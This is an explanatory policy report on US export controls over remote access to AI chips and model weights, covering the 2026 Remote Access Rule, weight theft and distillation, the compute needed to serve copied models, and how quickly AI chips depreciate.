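The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have covered rented compute as part of a much broader set of export controls. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Eighteen allies and partners were exempt, and for many other countries the bureau would presume approval of licence applications up to a national cap. Large cloud companies could apply for a standing authorization to build data centers abroad if they kept at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries and met conditions on security and access. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, which would have made it harder for foreign data centers to train such models for Chinese customers.

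Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but that month the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) summarizes the policy statement that the bureau issued at the same time. The bureau now considered it a "red flag" to supply chips to a cloud provider that trained AI models for a company based in China, because the models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A foreign company that trained such models could end up on the Entity List, the American export blacklist. The bureau did not say that renting computing power to Chinese companies for training was itself a violation.

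Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the 2018 law to cover foreign adversaries' access to American technology through cloud services. The bureau argued for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. The bill had some support in both parties but had not become law when WilmerHale described it in November 2026. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

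The department can control remote use more easily when it is already licensing the chips, because exporters are in a weak position to object to conditions on a licence they need. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires buyers, as a condition of sale, to check who is using the chips and keep out unauthorized remote users. Remote use is harder to control on a chip that went to Malaysia years ago, when it didn't need a licence.

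### How the 2026 rule reaches a service

The bureau released the Remote Access Rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an "interim final rule", which applies at once while the public comments on it, in this case until January 19, 2027. The release came the week after Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia, which had increased concern that China could rent Nvidia's chips through Southeast Asia, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. The department's own announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing the work. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. (The title has "Super Intelligence"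 where other people would write "AI" because an executive order now requires the term.)

Under the main provision, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data center outside the United States that provides, or will provide, a total of more than 12 million TPP to or for companies based in China, Macau or 21 other countries under arms embargo. No general exemption applies, and the bureau will decide on applications case by case, so the rule restricts large rentals without banning them.

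This provision covers new shipments. To reach chips already abroad, the bureau relies on its definition of a transfer within a country, which is a change in who uses an item or what they use it for. Ordinarily, this means something like one company in Bangkok selling a machine to another. Under the new rule, a data center also makes a transfer when it starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies, although the chips stay in the same rack and keep the same owner. The operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. The United States therefore licenses the use of a chip for a particular service, without formally licensing the service. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule more directly, as requiring licences for services that companies provide by using the items.

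Nuclear suppliers have long controlled what happens to their goods after delivery. Under American cooperation agreements, a partner country needs consent from the United States before it reprocesses US-supplied spent fuel, even in its own plant. The partner's government accepts that condition when it signs the agreement. The Remote Access Rule, by contrast, applies to a data center operator in Malaysia whether or not Malaysia agrees, because the United States claims jurisdiction over the chips wherever they are.

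### Twelve million TPP in practice

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit works out at

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

The National Law Review made the same calculation for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
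| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The limit is low, equal to four racks of current hardware. The 4,696 B200s that DataSection plans to install near Bangkok come to about 169 million TPP, fourteen times the limit, so Chinese companies could rent only about 7 percent of them without triggering the rule. Moonshot reportedly sought clusters of 8,000 or more chips in Europe, which would have exceeded the limit about tenfold if the chips were H100s. Renting 758 H100s, enough to reach the limit, costs about $20 million a year at the earlier assumption of $3 per chip-hour, which a well-funded startup can pay.

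The limit of 12 million is a policy choice, not a physical threshold. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, the limit prevents the use of chips at a level that could train or run advanced models. This is roughly right for training, because under the same assumptions as before, 758 H100s need about 380 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, and few developers would wait that long. But the limit does not prevent companies from running advanced models. Kimi K3, one of China's largest models, takes up 2.8 terabytes if each weight is one byte, which fits into the memory of 35 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. A company that stays under the limit could run about twenty copies, each of which can serve many users at once.

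TPP also measures speed, so the limit applies to how much computing power a customer can use at one time, whatever the length of the contract. A Chinese company that rents 1,500 H100s for a month exceeds the limit, while one that rents 750 for a year stays below it and gets six times as much computing. Because the limit is fixed, it will become less meaningful as training methods improve, like every other compute threshold.

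The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders let each buyer receive 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. The new limit is less than half that, and WilmerHale calls it "notably low". The old allowance applied to purchases by buyers in general and renewed every January, so a company could have built up 5,100 H100s over three years. The new limit never renews, but it counts only what Chinese and other restricted companies use. A Norwegian provider with no such customers can own a million chips without the limit applying.

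### Splitting and linking

The simplest way to stay just under a fixed limit is to spread a customer's computing over several buildings. The bureau anticipated this and counts "linked data centers" as one if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. The sites need only digital links, not a dedicated cable between them, so in effect distant sites can count as one cluster. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the chips they rent to Chinese companies apart from the rest.

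The definition fits one operator with several sites much better than one customer with several operators. A developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies and train a single model on all 7,000 with a method like DiLoCo. Each company would provide about 11 million TPP, which is under the limit. A prosecutor might call the ten sites linked because they copy data among themselves during the run, but the developer's own software links them, and none of the companies need know that the other nine exist. Without that knowledge, it is hard to see which company would have broken the rule. The method wastes compute and slows training, which makes it a nuisance for the largest runs but still practical for medium ones.

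The bureau's current interpretation of the 2023 rule adds a separate test. A shipment counts as "for" a Chinese company if that company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data center, which the bureau takes to mean using more than half of its total compute. The two tests cover different cases. A company that rents 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a small data center uses 9.5 million TPP, which is under the new limit but more than half of the site's compute. One that rents 1,000 of 4,000 uses only a quarter of the site's compute but exceeds the limit. Nvidia reportedly gave instructions to keep Chinese customers to 49 percent of a data center's capacity, just under half, so it may have had this reading in mind.

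### What a seller has to know

The scheme depends on the seller's knowledge, which in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't escape liability by avoiding questions. The new rule goes further. If a data center doesn't answer the seller's questions about its customers, the bureau presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use. That presumption replaces much of the evidence of knowledge that a prosecutor would normally have to present.

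The seller has to consider who the data center's customers work for as well as who owns them. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule covers a customer from an unrestricted country if it trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. On a literal reading, a Singapore startup that rents 1,000 H100s and sells chatbot access to a bank in Shanghai could bring the data center it rents from under the rule. The bureau seems unlikely to pursue such cases, but a cautious seller still has to ask about them.

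A seller that ships without a licence must tell the buyer that a later switch to a restricted use will require one. The data center is then largely responsible for noticing such a change, and the seller may not hear of it until the next order, so National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) advises suppliers to watch for changes of use after delivery. This will be expensive for a supplier with hundreds of customers, and much of the work will be reading other companies' paperwork.

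The rule makes one exception, for data centers that provide computing only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products, services or content to users. The bureau says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception could greatly benefit ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations. The arrangement must be reported to the bureau, and the system must not include generative AI. But the exception depends on what the chips are computing, which is hardest to see for a provider that rents out whole servers. Recommender systems and language models run on the same chips, so a customer could declare a recommender and also run a language model. Steady full-speed operation might reveal that a language model is being trained, but training the recommender could look similar.

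### Licences by destination

The bureau also now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, regardless of who will use them, because it considers the risk of diversion there too high. It can add more countries, and it threatens those that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions.

Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports will give the bureau something close to a register of new chips going to American companies in the five countries, but not of chips that arrived earlier. The exemption also covers shipments whose end user is American. DataSection is a Japanese company with a data center in Thailand,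 but its customer is based in the United States. Whether DataSection needs a licence may depend on whether a company that only rents the chips counts as their end user.

The rule's summary lists five countries, while Holland & Knight adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals in which all parties have advance approval. The firm calls this requirement new, but exporters already needed licences for most of the Middle East, so the exception may matter more in practice than the requirement.

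The rule doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, because their chips haven't been exported. A Chinese company that can't rent 10,000 chips in Johor can still try to rent them in Texas. The exemption has some logic, since the American government can subpoena a provider in Texas and shut off its customer. Still, the rule restricts where Chinese companies rent more than whether they rent. Oracle and Google, which already rent to ByteDance, could in principle serve it from American sites. WilmerHale notes that their foreign data centers get no exception from the 12 million limit.

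### Whether the law allows it

The bureau describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". The best argument for this description is that the regulations already treated a change of use as a transfer. If a factory in Thailand switched a controlled machine from making car parts to making missiles, few people would doubt that the bureau could require a licence, even though the machine had not moved. On this view, renting chips to a Chinese developer is also a change of use.

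WilmerHale doubts that the statute goes that far. The firm reads the rule as an attempt to regulate a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies, which the bureau used to say was outside its regulations. The bureau's support for the Remote Access Security Act adds to the doubt, because asking Congress for a power suggests that the bureau lacks it. That inference isn't conclusive, since agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they think they have in order to avoid litigation. Still, the new rule does much of what the bill would have done, and a court might well take that into account.

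The missile example also shows where the bureau's argument is weakest. A missile factory has one user, who owns the machine and decides what it makes. A cloud provider rents the same machines to changing customers, so its own use of them is the same before and after a Chinese customer arrives. The bureau can find a transfer only by treating the remote customer as the real user of the chip, which is the point in dispute.

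The deadline for existing arrangements has an even weaker legal basis. A data center that was already renting more than the limit to Chinese companies on November 19, 2026 must obtain a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the bureau does not say which prohibition such a licence would lift. If a contract from 2025 simply continues, nobody has shipped anything and the use hasn't changed, so there seems to be no transfer to license. The threat is still effective, because an operator that wants to buy chips next year can't risk ignoring it.

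Courts may take years to settle these questions. The 2018 act exempts the bureau's work from most of the general statute that companies use to challenge federal regulations, so the first court test may come when the government penalizes someone. Companies that depend on American chips have little reason to risk a penalty to get a ruling.

### Whether it was already illegal

The bureau also claims that part of the restriction dates from 2023. The preamble to the new rule states that the 2023 control "is not, and has never been" limited to shipments where a Chinese company was the recipient or end user in the usual sense. On this reading, anyone who has exported chips to a foreign data center since November 2023 primarily for a Chinese company's use needed a licence, and those without one "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about past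 data centers "contestable". Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access, and the National Law Review compares the bureau's claim to a conjuring trick.

The claim is stronger than the ridicule suggests, because it can be true without contradicting the old guidance on computational capacity. That guidance concerned the provider and its service, while the claim concerns the exporter at the moment of shipment. A server maker plausibly ships chips for a firm in Shanghai if it sends 5,000 of them to a shell company in Malaysia, knowing that the Shanghai firm ordered them and will use them all.

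The Bureau of Industry and Security's own conduct is harder to explain. In May 2025 it called training for Chinese companies a red flag. A year later, its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences for chips, and dated the requirement to November 2023. The guidance did not mention renting, and even told legitimate data center operators that it did not oblige them to stop using their chips "until further notice". It answered a narrower question, so the omission proves little by itself, but a company that read it in June 2026 would not have guessed that its rental contracts might be illegal.

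The 2023 wording also does not contain the 50 percent test, at least in the parts of the regulation that Holland & Knight quotes. The bureau's reading seems strong where a Chinese company ordered the chips or had reserved all of them before they shipped. It is much weaker for a general-purpose data center where Chinese customers happened to use 51 percent, and weakest where they reached that share only after delivery.

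Providers with mostly Chinese customers need a licence to keep serving them, and the application has to describe the arrangement. If the arrangement began in 2024, the application may be evidence that somebody broke the law as the bureau now interprets it. Some providers may therefore prefer to drop these customers quietly or limit them to 757 H100s.

### Who is likely to comply

Large suppliers will probably take the rule seriously, because Nvidia and the big server makers have a lot to lose. Like customer checks generally, the rule is weakest against small operators with one or two customers. They can give false answers on the form, and the seller has few ways to find out. By relying on these forms, the bureau has put itself in the position of a nuclear inspector who reads the operator's books but rarely enters the plant.

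If providers apply for licences before the February deadline, the bureau will have the first official figures on how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad, though it need not publish them. Current estimates rest on analysts' remarks and leaks about single contracts.

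## Model weights as an output that can be copied

When a training run ends, the developer has a set of files containing the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. Sending it over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes

10^12 × 8 ÷ 10^9 = 8,000 seconds,

or about 2.2 hours. Developers often keep two bytes per weight, which doubles the time, and they can squeeze a weight into half a byte if they accept somewhat worse answers. The recipient also needs a short program that combines the weights in the right order and a list of the tokens the model knows, but these add only a few megabytes. The training data can stay behind. So can the chips, which are free for the next customer the same day.

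### Fuel runs out and files don't

Using nuclear material consumes it. Reactor fuel that starts at 4.5 percent uranium-235 comes out a few years later with less than 1 percent, and a bomb destroys its own core. Until it is used, a kilogram of material can be in only one place, so a thief who takes it leaves the store a kilogram short. Nuclear accounting depends on this shortfall, which shows up as material unaccounted for. Copying a model's weights creates no shortfall, because the owner still has the file and the records still match.

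(Nuclear material can multiply in a limited sense, because a breeder reactor makes more plutonium than it burns. But doubling a stock that way takes many years and a reactor.)

Security teams have to watch for the copying itself, which is easier because a model's weights file is much larger than its answers. A service that produces a million tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each, sends out only 32 megabits per second. If the operator caps outgoing traffic at 50 megabits per second, sending out a 1 TB file takes at least 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, even if the thief has the whole connection. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing traffic in this way. The cap does not stop an employee who can change it or carry a drive out of the building, and each additional data center that runs the model must also be guarded.

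### What a right of return could mean

Since 1978, American law has required nuclear cooperation agreements to include a right of return. If a partner without nuclear weapons sets off a nuclear explosive or ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, the United States may demand back the material and equipment it supplied. The right also covers plutonium that the partner made with that equipment.

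Recovering nuclear exports works much better when the holder agrees to return them. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. Canada stopped cooperating, but the reactor ran until 2010. By contrast, the United States and Russia have together taken back several tonnes of highly enriched uranium from research reactors abroad, and officials could weigh what arrived and compare it with what they had sent.

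A supplier that demands the return of model weights can only ask the customer to delete every copy. The customer can certify in writing that it has, and a court can punish it if a copy turns up later, but no inspection can establish that no other copy exists. A supplier that wants a usable right of return therefore has to avoid handing over a readable file. It could encrypt the weights and release the key only to particular chips, which would decrypt the weights inside protected memory. If the customer broke the terms, the supplier would withhold the next key.

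Locking model weights with a key has a nuclear precedent. Permissive action links lock a warhead until someone with authority releases it with a code, and Klyman and Piliero note that the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union. They quote Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, who wants an equivalent for AI that even rivals would choose to use. A key for weights would work rather like a supplier's control over reactor fuel, since the customer could keep the installation but not run it for long without the supplier. The key protects the model only until someone extracts the weights from the hardware, which is in the customer's hands. In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat several of the protections against extraction with equipment costing less than $1,000.

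### Nuclear designs spread too

Nuclear technology also includes plenty of information that people can copy, so comparing weights only with uranium overstates the contrast. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor to Urenco and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. His network later sold centrifuge technology abroad. The IAEA reported in 2008 that members of the network had held sensitive material on weapons electronically, and nobody can say how many copies exist. The network also shipped centrifuge parts, which are easier to move unnoticed than a reactor, for well over a decade before governments broke it up.

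Governments control nuclear information as well as nuclear goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules cover technology, meaning the knowledge needed to make or use listed items, but exempt information that is already public. A 1979 case illustrates the reason for such an exemption. The United States went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

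These leaks did less damage than they might have, because building a bomb takes fissile material as well as a design. When Libya gave up its program in December 2003, it had bought weapon drawings and large numbers of centrifuge components but had no working enrichment plant. Iran got its first centrifuge drawings in 1987 but did not announce that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade until 2006. Secrecy and politics account for some of those nineteen years, but much of the time went into manufacturing, even though the drawings made it easier.

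A weights file is as easy to copy as a technical drawing, but its holder has much less left to build. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days, on the earlier assumption that each chip delivers 40 percent of its top speed. At $3 per chip-hour, that costs roughly $210 million. Someone who copies the weights can skip the training run and needs only enough chips to hold the model in memory. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each needs 13 H100s, or in practice two standard servers with eight each.

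The nuclear comparison is therefore less reassuring than it seems. Khan's customers still had to do the hardest and most conspicuous work, and governments could still stop them. By the time a model's weights leak, the developer has already finished training, the most expensive step.

### Open release

The simplest way for a model to spread is for its developer to post the weights online. Companies do this to attract users and outside improvements, among other reasons, but they can't reverse the release. A later licence change binds only people who choose to obey it.

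The important factor for controls is how far published models trail closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models matched the best closed models after about three months on average, using an index that combines many benchmarks. A year earlier it had estimated a lag of about a year, but it used a different method, so the two figures don't show that the lag shrank by a factor of four. The October 2025 estimate is also more than a year old, and it may understate the lag because developers can tune models to public tests and companies sometimes keep their strongest models private for months. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that many models one generation behind the leaders were free to download, which is consistent with either estimate.

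If the lag is somewhere between three months and a year, a government that guards closed weights perfectly gains about that much time. This can be valuable, for instance if software companies use it to fix the security holes that a new model can find. But it doesn't keep the capability from anyone permanently, and it is much shorter than the decades of delay that the nuclear regime aims for.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites open models as evidence against chip controls. It argues that hardware is no longer a reliable chokepoint because DeepSeek produced a competitive open model without the most advanced chips, through better memory management and synthetic data. But DeepSeek still had good chips. It reported training its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which are H100s with slower links that Nvidia made for China and could sell there until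 the rules tightened in October 2023. The case does show that once one company has paid to train a model and published it, every other company can build on it, including those that could never have bought 2,048 H800s.

### Theft

The best-known leak of model weights was of LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights. Meta offered it in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week somebody had posted the files for anyone to download. Meta could identify the people it had approved, but it could not recall the copies.

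For closed models, the public evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns theft of related technical knowledge, not the weights themselves. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While setting up a company in China, he had copied confidential documents to his personal account. They described Google's AI chips and the systems that connect them. The documents were more like centrifuge drawings than weights, because a recipient would still have had to build the machines.

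The shortage of public cases does not show that weights are safe, because a company may not notice a copy, and one that does has commercial reasons to keep quiet. In 2024, RAND researchers listed 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights, from bribing staff to tampering with equipment before delivery, and judged that holding off the most capable states would take security well beyond what companies then had. The public record of nuclear theft is also incomplete, but a missing kilogram of plutonium at least leaves a discrepancy in the inventory that someone can investigate.

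### Distillation

A developer can also acquire much of a model's ability without touching its weights. In distillation, it proceeds roughly like this:

1. It writes or collects a large set of questions, often hard ones in programming, mathematics or multi-step tasks.
2. It sends them to the stronger model through the ordinary paid service and saves the answers, with the reasoning if the service displays it.
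3. It trains its own model to produce the same answers.

The student is a new model with different weights, and it tends to learn the skills the questions covered and miss others. But training it can take very little compute. In early 2025 a team led from Stanford trained an open 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba on 1,000 questions paired with reasoning from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, about 7 chip-hours, and the result beat an early version of OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics. Most of the ability was already in Alibaba's model, which had taken far more compute to train. The 1,000 examples seem to have taught it to use that ability by reasoning at greater length.

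The evidence of industrial-scale distillation consists mostly of accusations. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The White House added its disputed accusation about Kimi K3 in July. The accusers are either competitors of the accused or a government trying to restrict them, and outsiders can't check the account records they hold.

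Anthropic argued that its findings strengthen the case for export controls, because distilling at this scale takes advanced chips. The arithmetic supports this only in part. Suppose each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens. Training a model with a trillion weights on all of them once takes about

6 × 10^12 × 16 × 10^6 × 2,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP,

which is 0.2 percent of a run of 10^26. About 550 H100s could do it in ten days. Chip controls have a larger effect on the model that the student starts out as, which somebody has to pretrain, and on the reinforcement learning that developers add afterwards. Against distillation itself, the company that owns the stronger model is better placed to act. It can limit accounts, look for unusual patterns in the questions and hide the model's reasoning, although every restriction also inconveniences honest customers.

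### Running the copies

People who defend chip controls reply that a file does nothing on its own, and that running a large model for many users takes a great many chips. DeepSeek's published figures for its own service make it possible to estimate how many. On one day in February 2025, the service used an average of about 1,800 H800 chips to process users' questions and generate 168 billion tokens of answers, or about 93 million answer tokens per chip.

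We assume that a copied model with a trillion weights produces 50 million tokens per chip per day. This is lower than DeepSeek's figure because DeepSeek's model had only 671 billion weights and its engineers are unusually good at running models efficiently. We also assume that a casual user needs 10,000 tokens a day, and that an agent (a copy of the model working on tasks by itself around the clock) produces 50 tokens a second, or 4.3 million a day.

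| Use of the copied model | Tokens a day | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 casual users, or 185 agents | 0.8 billion | 16 |
| 100 million casual users | 1 trillion | 20,000 |
| 1 million agents | 4.3 trillion | 86,000 |

These numbers could easily be three times too high or too low. Small operators would be less efficient than the table suggests, because DeepSeek's efficiency came partly from spreading one model over many servers. Agents that reread long documents at every step also need more computing than their output implies. New chips and better software, on the other hand, would raise efficiency.

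Even so, the top and bottom rows differ by more than a thousandfold, and they matter for different purposes of chip control. A criminal group that wants help breaking into computers, or a laboratory that wants to study a rival's model, needs only the 16 chips in the top row, which it can rent or smuggle without much trouble. It may not even need those. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a single high-end gaming card could run open models about as capable as the best closed models of six to twelve months earlier. Once the weights are available, controls on data-center chips do almost nothing to prevent this kind of harm.

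A country that wants AI to do a large share of its office work, or to run thousands of research projects at once, needs the bottom row or far more. For such a country the reply is strong, because free weights do not provide chips, and it will want more chips as the models become more useful. The limit is looser for China than people making this argument sometimes imply, because the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's central estimate of smuggling could run more than 7 million agents if they did nothing else. But a country with five times the chips can run five times as many copies of the same model, whether it trained, bought or stole the model. Uranium has no counterpart to this, because a state's supply of uranium limits how many bombs it can make, while only hardware limits how many copies of a model it can run.

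Copied weights also become outdated. If open models catch up with a closed one within a year, a thief has about a year to profit from it before everyone has an equivalent. To stay near the frontier, the thief has to steal again or train a new model, and training requires chips. This matters less for misuse, since a model that can write a working attack on unpatched software in January can still do so in December if the software remains unpatched.

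Chatham House proposes adding controls on the use of models, by restricting "what queries can be run, at what scale and by whom", and checking who gets access to frontier systems through the cloud. These controls would help prevent distillation and misuse of closed models, because the company that hosts the model sees every query. They wouldn't affect a model that people have already downloaded.

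### The American control on closed weights

American regulations briefly treated weights as a controlled good in their own right. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added category 4E091 to the export control list, covering the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said its expanded controls were necessary to protect national security and foreign policy interests. Swanson's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists the misuses BIS was concerned about, including weapons development, cyber operations and mass surveillance.

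A company needed a licence to send such weights to any country. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, the bureau would by default deny licences for users based outside the United States and the allies on its list. Companies based in the listed countries could receive weights under an exception if they stored them in a facility that met baseline security standards. Secure storage abroad was the part of the bureau's strategy aimed most directly at theft. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes it as one of three parts, along with the licences and the exceptions.

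The control also covered weights made abroad. If a data center in Malaysia trained a large enough model on American chips, the weights counted as a product of American technology and needed a licence to move. This resembles the nuclear right of return, which extends to plutonium that a partner makes in an American reactor. The rule extended the idea to customers of American data centers through a warning to cloud companies. The warning, in the text of BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, required a cloud company to be suspicious when it helped certain foreign customers train a model above the threshold. Hogan Lovells explains that the company should ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, the company had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

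The bureau exempted published weights, along with closed models weaker than the strongest published one, with strength measured by the operations used in training. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* adds that a closed model built on an open one stayed exempt if the extra training was no more than 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the total, whichever was higher. Because the exemption depended on the strongest published model, the threshold could rise without a new rule. If a Chinese company published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, American companies could then export closed models up to that size without a licence. This is a sensible way to regulate something that people can copy, because, like the nuclear rules, it stops guarding information once the public has it. But it also meant that any foreign developer with enough chips could loosen the American control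 by publishing its own model. Operations are also a rough measure of strength, since an efficient model with less training can be better than a wasteful one with more.

The bureau acknowledged that it knew of no model that met the criteria in January 2025, though it expected the most advanced ones to do so soon. It never enforced the control and abandoned it with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. The Commerce Department said the requirements "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, as quoted in the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. According to Swanson, the bureau also objected that the rule gave trading partners second-tier status. These objections were to worldwide licensing, mostly of chips. Nobody in the government published an argument that controlling weights in particular was unworkable or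 unnecessary.

The category stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when the Remote Access Rule deleted it, along with the provision on weights made abroad. Holland & Knight describes the change as part of a move from worldwide licensing to more targeted controls. The bureau's announcement of the rule covers access to chips and servers and doesn't mention weights.

Losing the 2025 rule's licence requirement for weights may matter little for foreign data centers, because the new rule limits the training itself. A Chinese company that stays under the limit would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP. But the limit doesn't apply to compute rented in the United States. Under the 2025 rule, a Chinese company that trained a closed model of that size in Texas would have needed a licence to send the weights home, and the bureau would probably have refused it. Now the company can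 download the weights, subject only to general restrictions on weapons work and blacklisted companies.

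## How fast AI chips lose value

The claim that AI chips depreciate quickly can mean several things. A chip can break, or its resale price can fall. It can also work as well as it did when new but become uneconomical to run because later chips do the same job on much less electricity. In accounting, depreciation is the share of a machine's cost that a company counts as an expense each year. One kind of decline can happen without another. In 2026, the H100 fell further behind newer chips but became more expensive to rent.

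### How often chips break

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster of 128 V100s, data-center chips that Nvidia released in May 2018, entirely from second-hand parts. They used it for a year to run language models for real users and logged 58 faults. Fifty needed only a reset. The other eight needed a new part: five ordinary processors, two network cards and one V100. The researchers divided the eight failures by 128 chips and reported an annual failure rate of about 6 percent, but only one V100 failed, a rate of 0.8 percent. One failure is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The team had also stress-tested the chips beforehand and rejected the weak ones, so the rate is for old chips that had passed the test.

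New chips under heavy load seem to fail more often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and blamed nearly 60 percent of them, about 246, on the chips or their memory. That works out at

246 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 10 percent

of the chips a year. Some of them will have worked again after a reset, so fewer needed replacing. But even if every fault had destroyed a chip, about 53 percent of the chips would still work after six years at that rate. Breakage alone can't explain why a company would retire most of its chips within five or six years.

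The operators of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, run chips intensively for five to six years, keeping them busy 85 to 94 percent of the time, and then give them lighter work for several more years, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026). To calculate carbon emissions, the study spreads the emissions from manufacturing the machine's 1,456 H100s over ten years, six of intensive use and four of light use. Those chips arrived only in 2024, so the ten years are a projection from older equipment. A cloud company might stop using the same hardware much sooner because, unlike a research center, it can lose customers to a rival with faster chips.

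### What old chips sell for

The V100 cost $10,000 at launch, and the A100, which followed it in May 2020, cost $12,000. By March 2026, according to eBay listings that Cao and colleagues collected, the 16-gigabyte V100 sold for about $60 and the 40-gigabyte A100 for about $1,900. The V100 had therefore lost an average of 48 percent of its value a year and the A100 27 percent. The researchers fitted each chip's prices to a curve:

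P(t) = P0 · exp(−(t/τ)^β)

P0 is the launch price and t is the chip's age in months. τ is the age at which the price has fallen to about 37 percent of P0. If β were 1, the chip would lose the same percentage every month, and a β above 1 means that the percentage grows as the chip ages. For the V100 they found τ = 48.3 months and β = 2.43. March 2026 was 94 months after its release, so the curve gives

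(94 ÷ 48.3)^2.43 ≈ 5.04
$10,000 × exp(−5.04) ≈ $65,

which is close to the $60 in the listings.

The curve is much less accurate at 72 months, where it gives a price of about $715. The researchers bought V100s at that age in May 2024 for $215 each. Buying in bulk may explain part of the gap, but is unlikely to explain a threefold difference. The researchers report an almost perfect statistical fit, but a curve with two adjustable parameters will pass close to a handful of points whether or not it describes the market.

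The researchers also have no used prices from a chip's first three or four years, when most units were still in use in large data centers. The curve puts a two-year-old V100 at about $8,300, but that figure is interpolated between the launch price and much later sales. Its forecasts look doubtful too. For the A100, with τ = 61.7 months and β = 4.66, it implies a fall from about $2,000 in March 2026 to about $180 by May 2027, which is unlikely for a chip that still earns good rent.

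The same study gives March 2026 second-hand prices for chips still in wide use. An H100 cost $18,500, compared with roughly $32,000 for a new one in 2024. An A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory cost $5,800, three times as much as the 40-gigabyte version, evidently because large language models need a lot of memory.

### Why electricity retires a chip that still works

An owner who has already paid for a chip has reason to run it as long as its earnings cover electricity, space and staff. Newer chips leave those costs unchanged but do the same work for less money, which lowers the price customers will pay for that work. Eventually the old chip earns less than its electricity costs.

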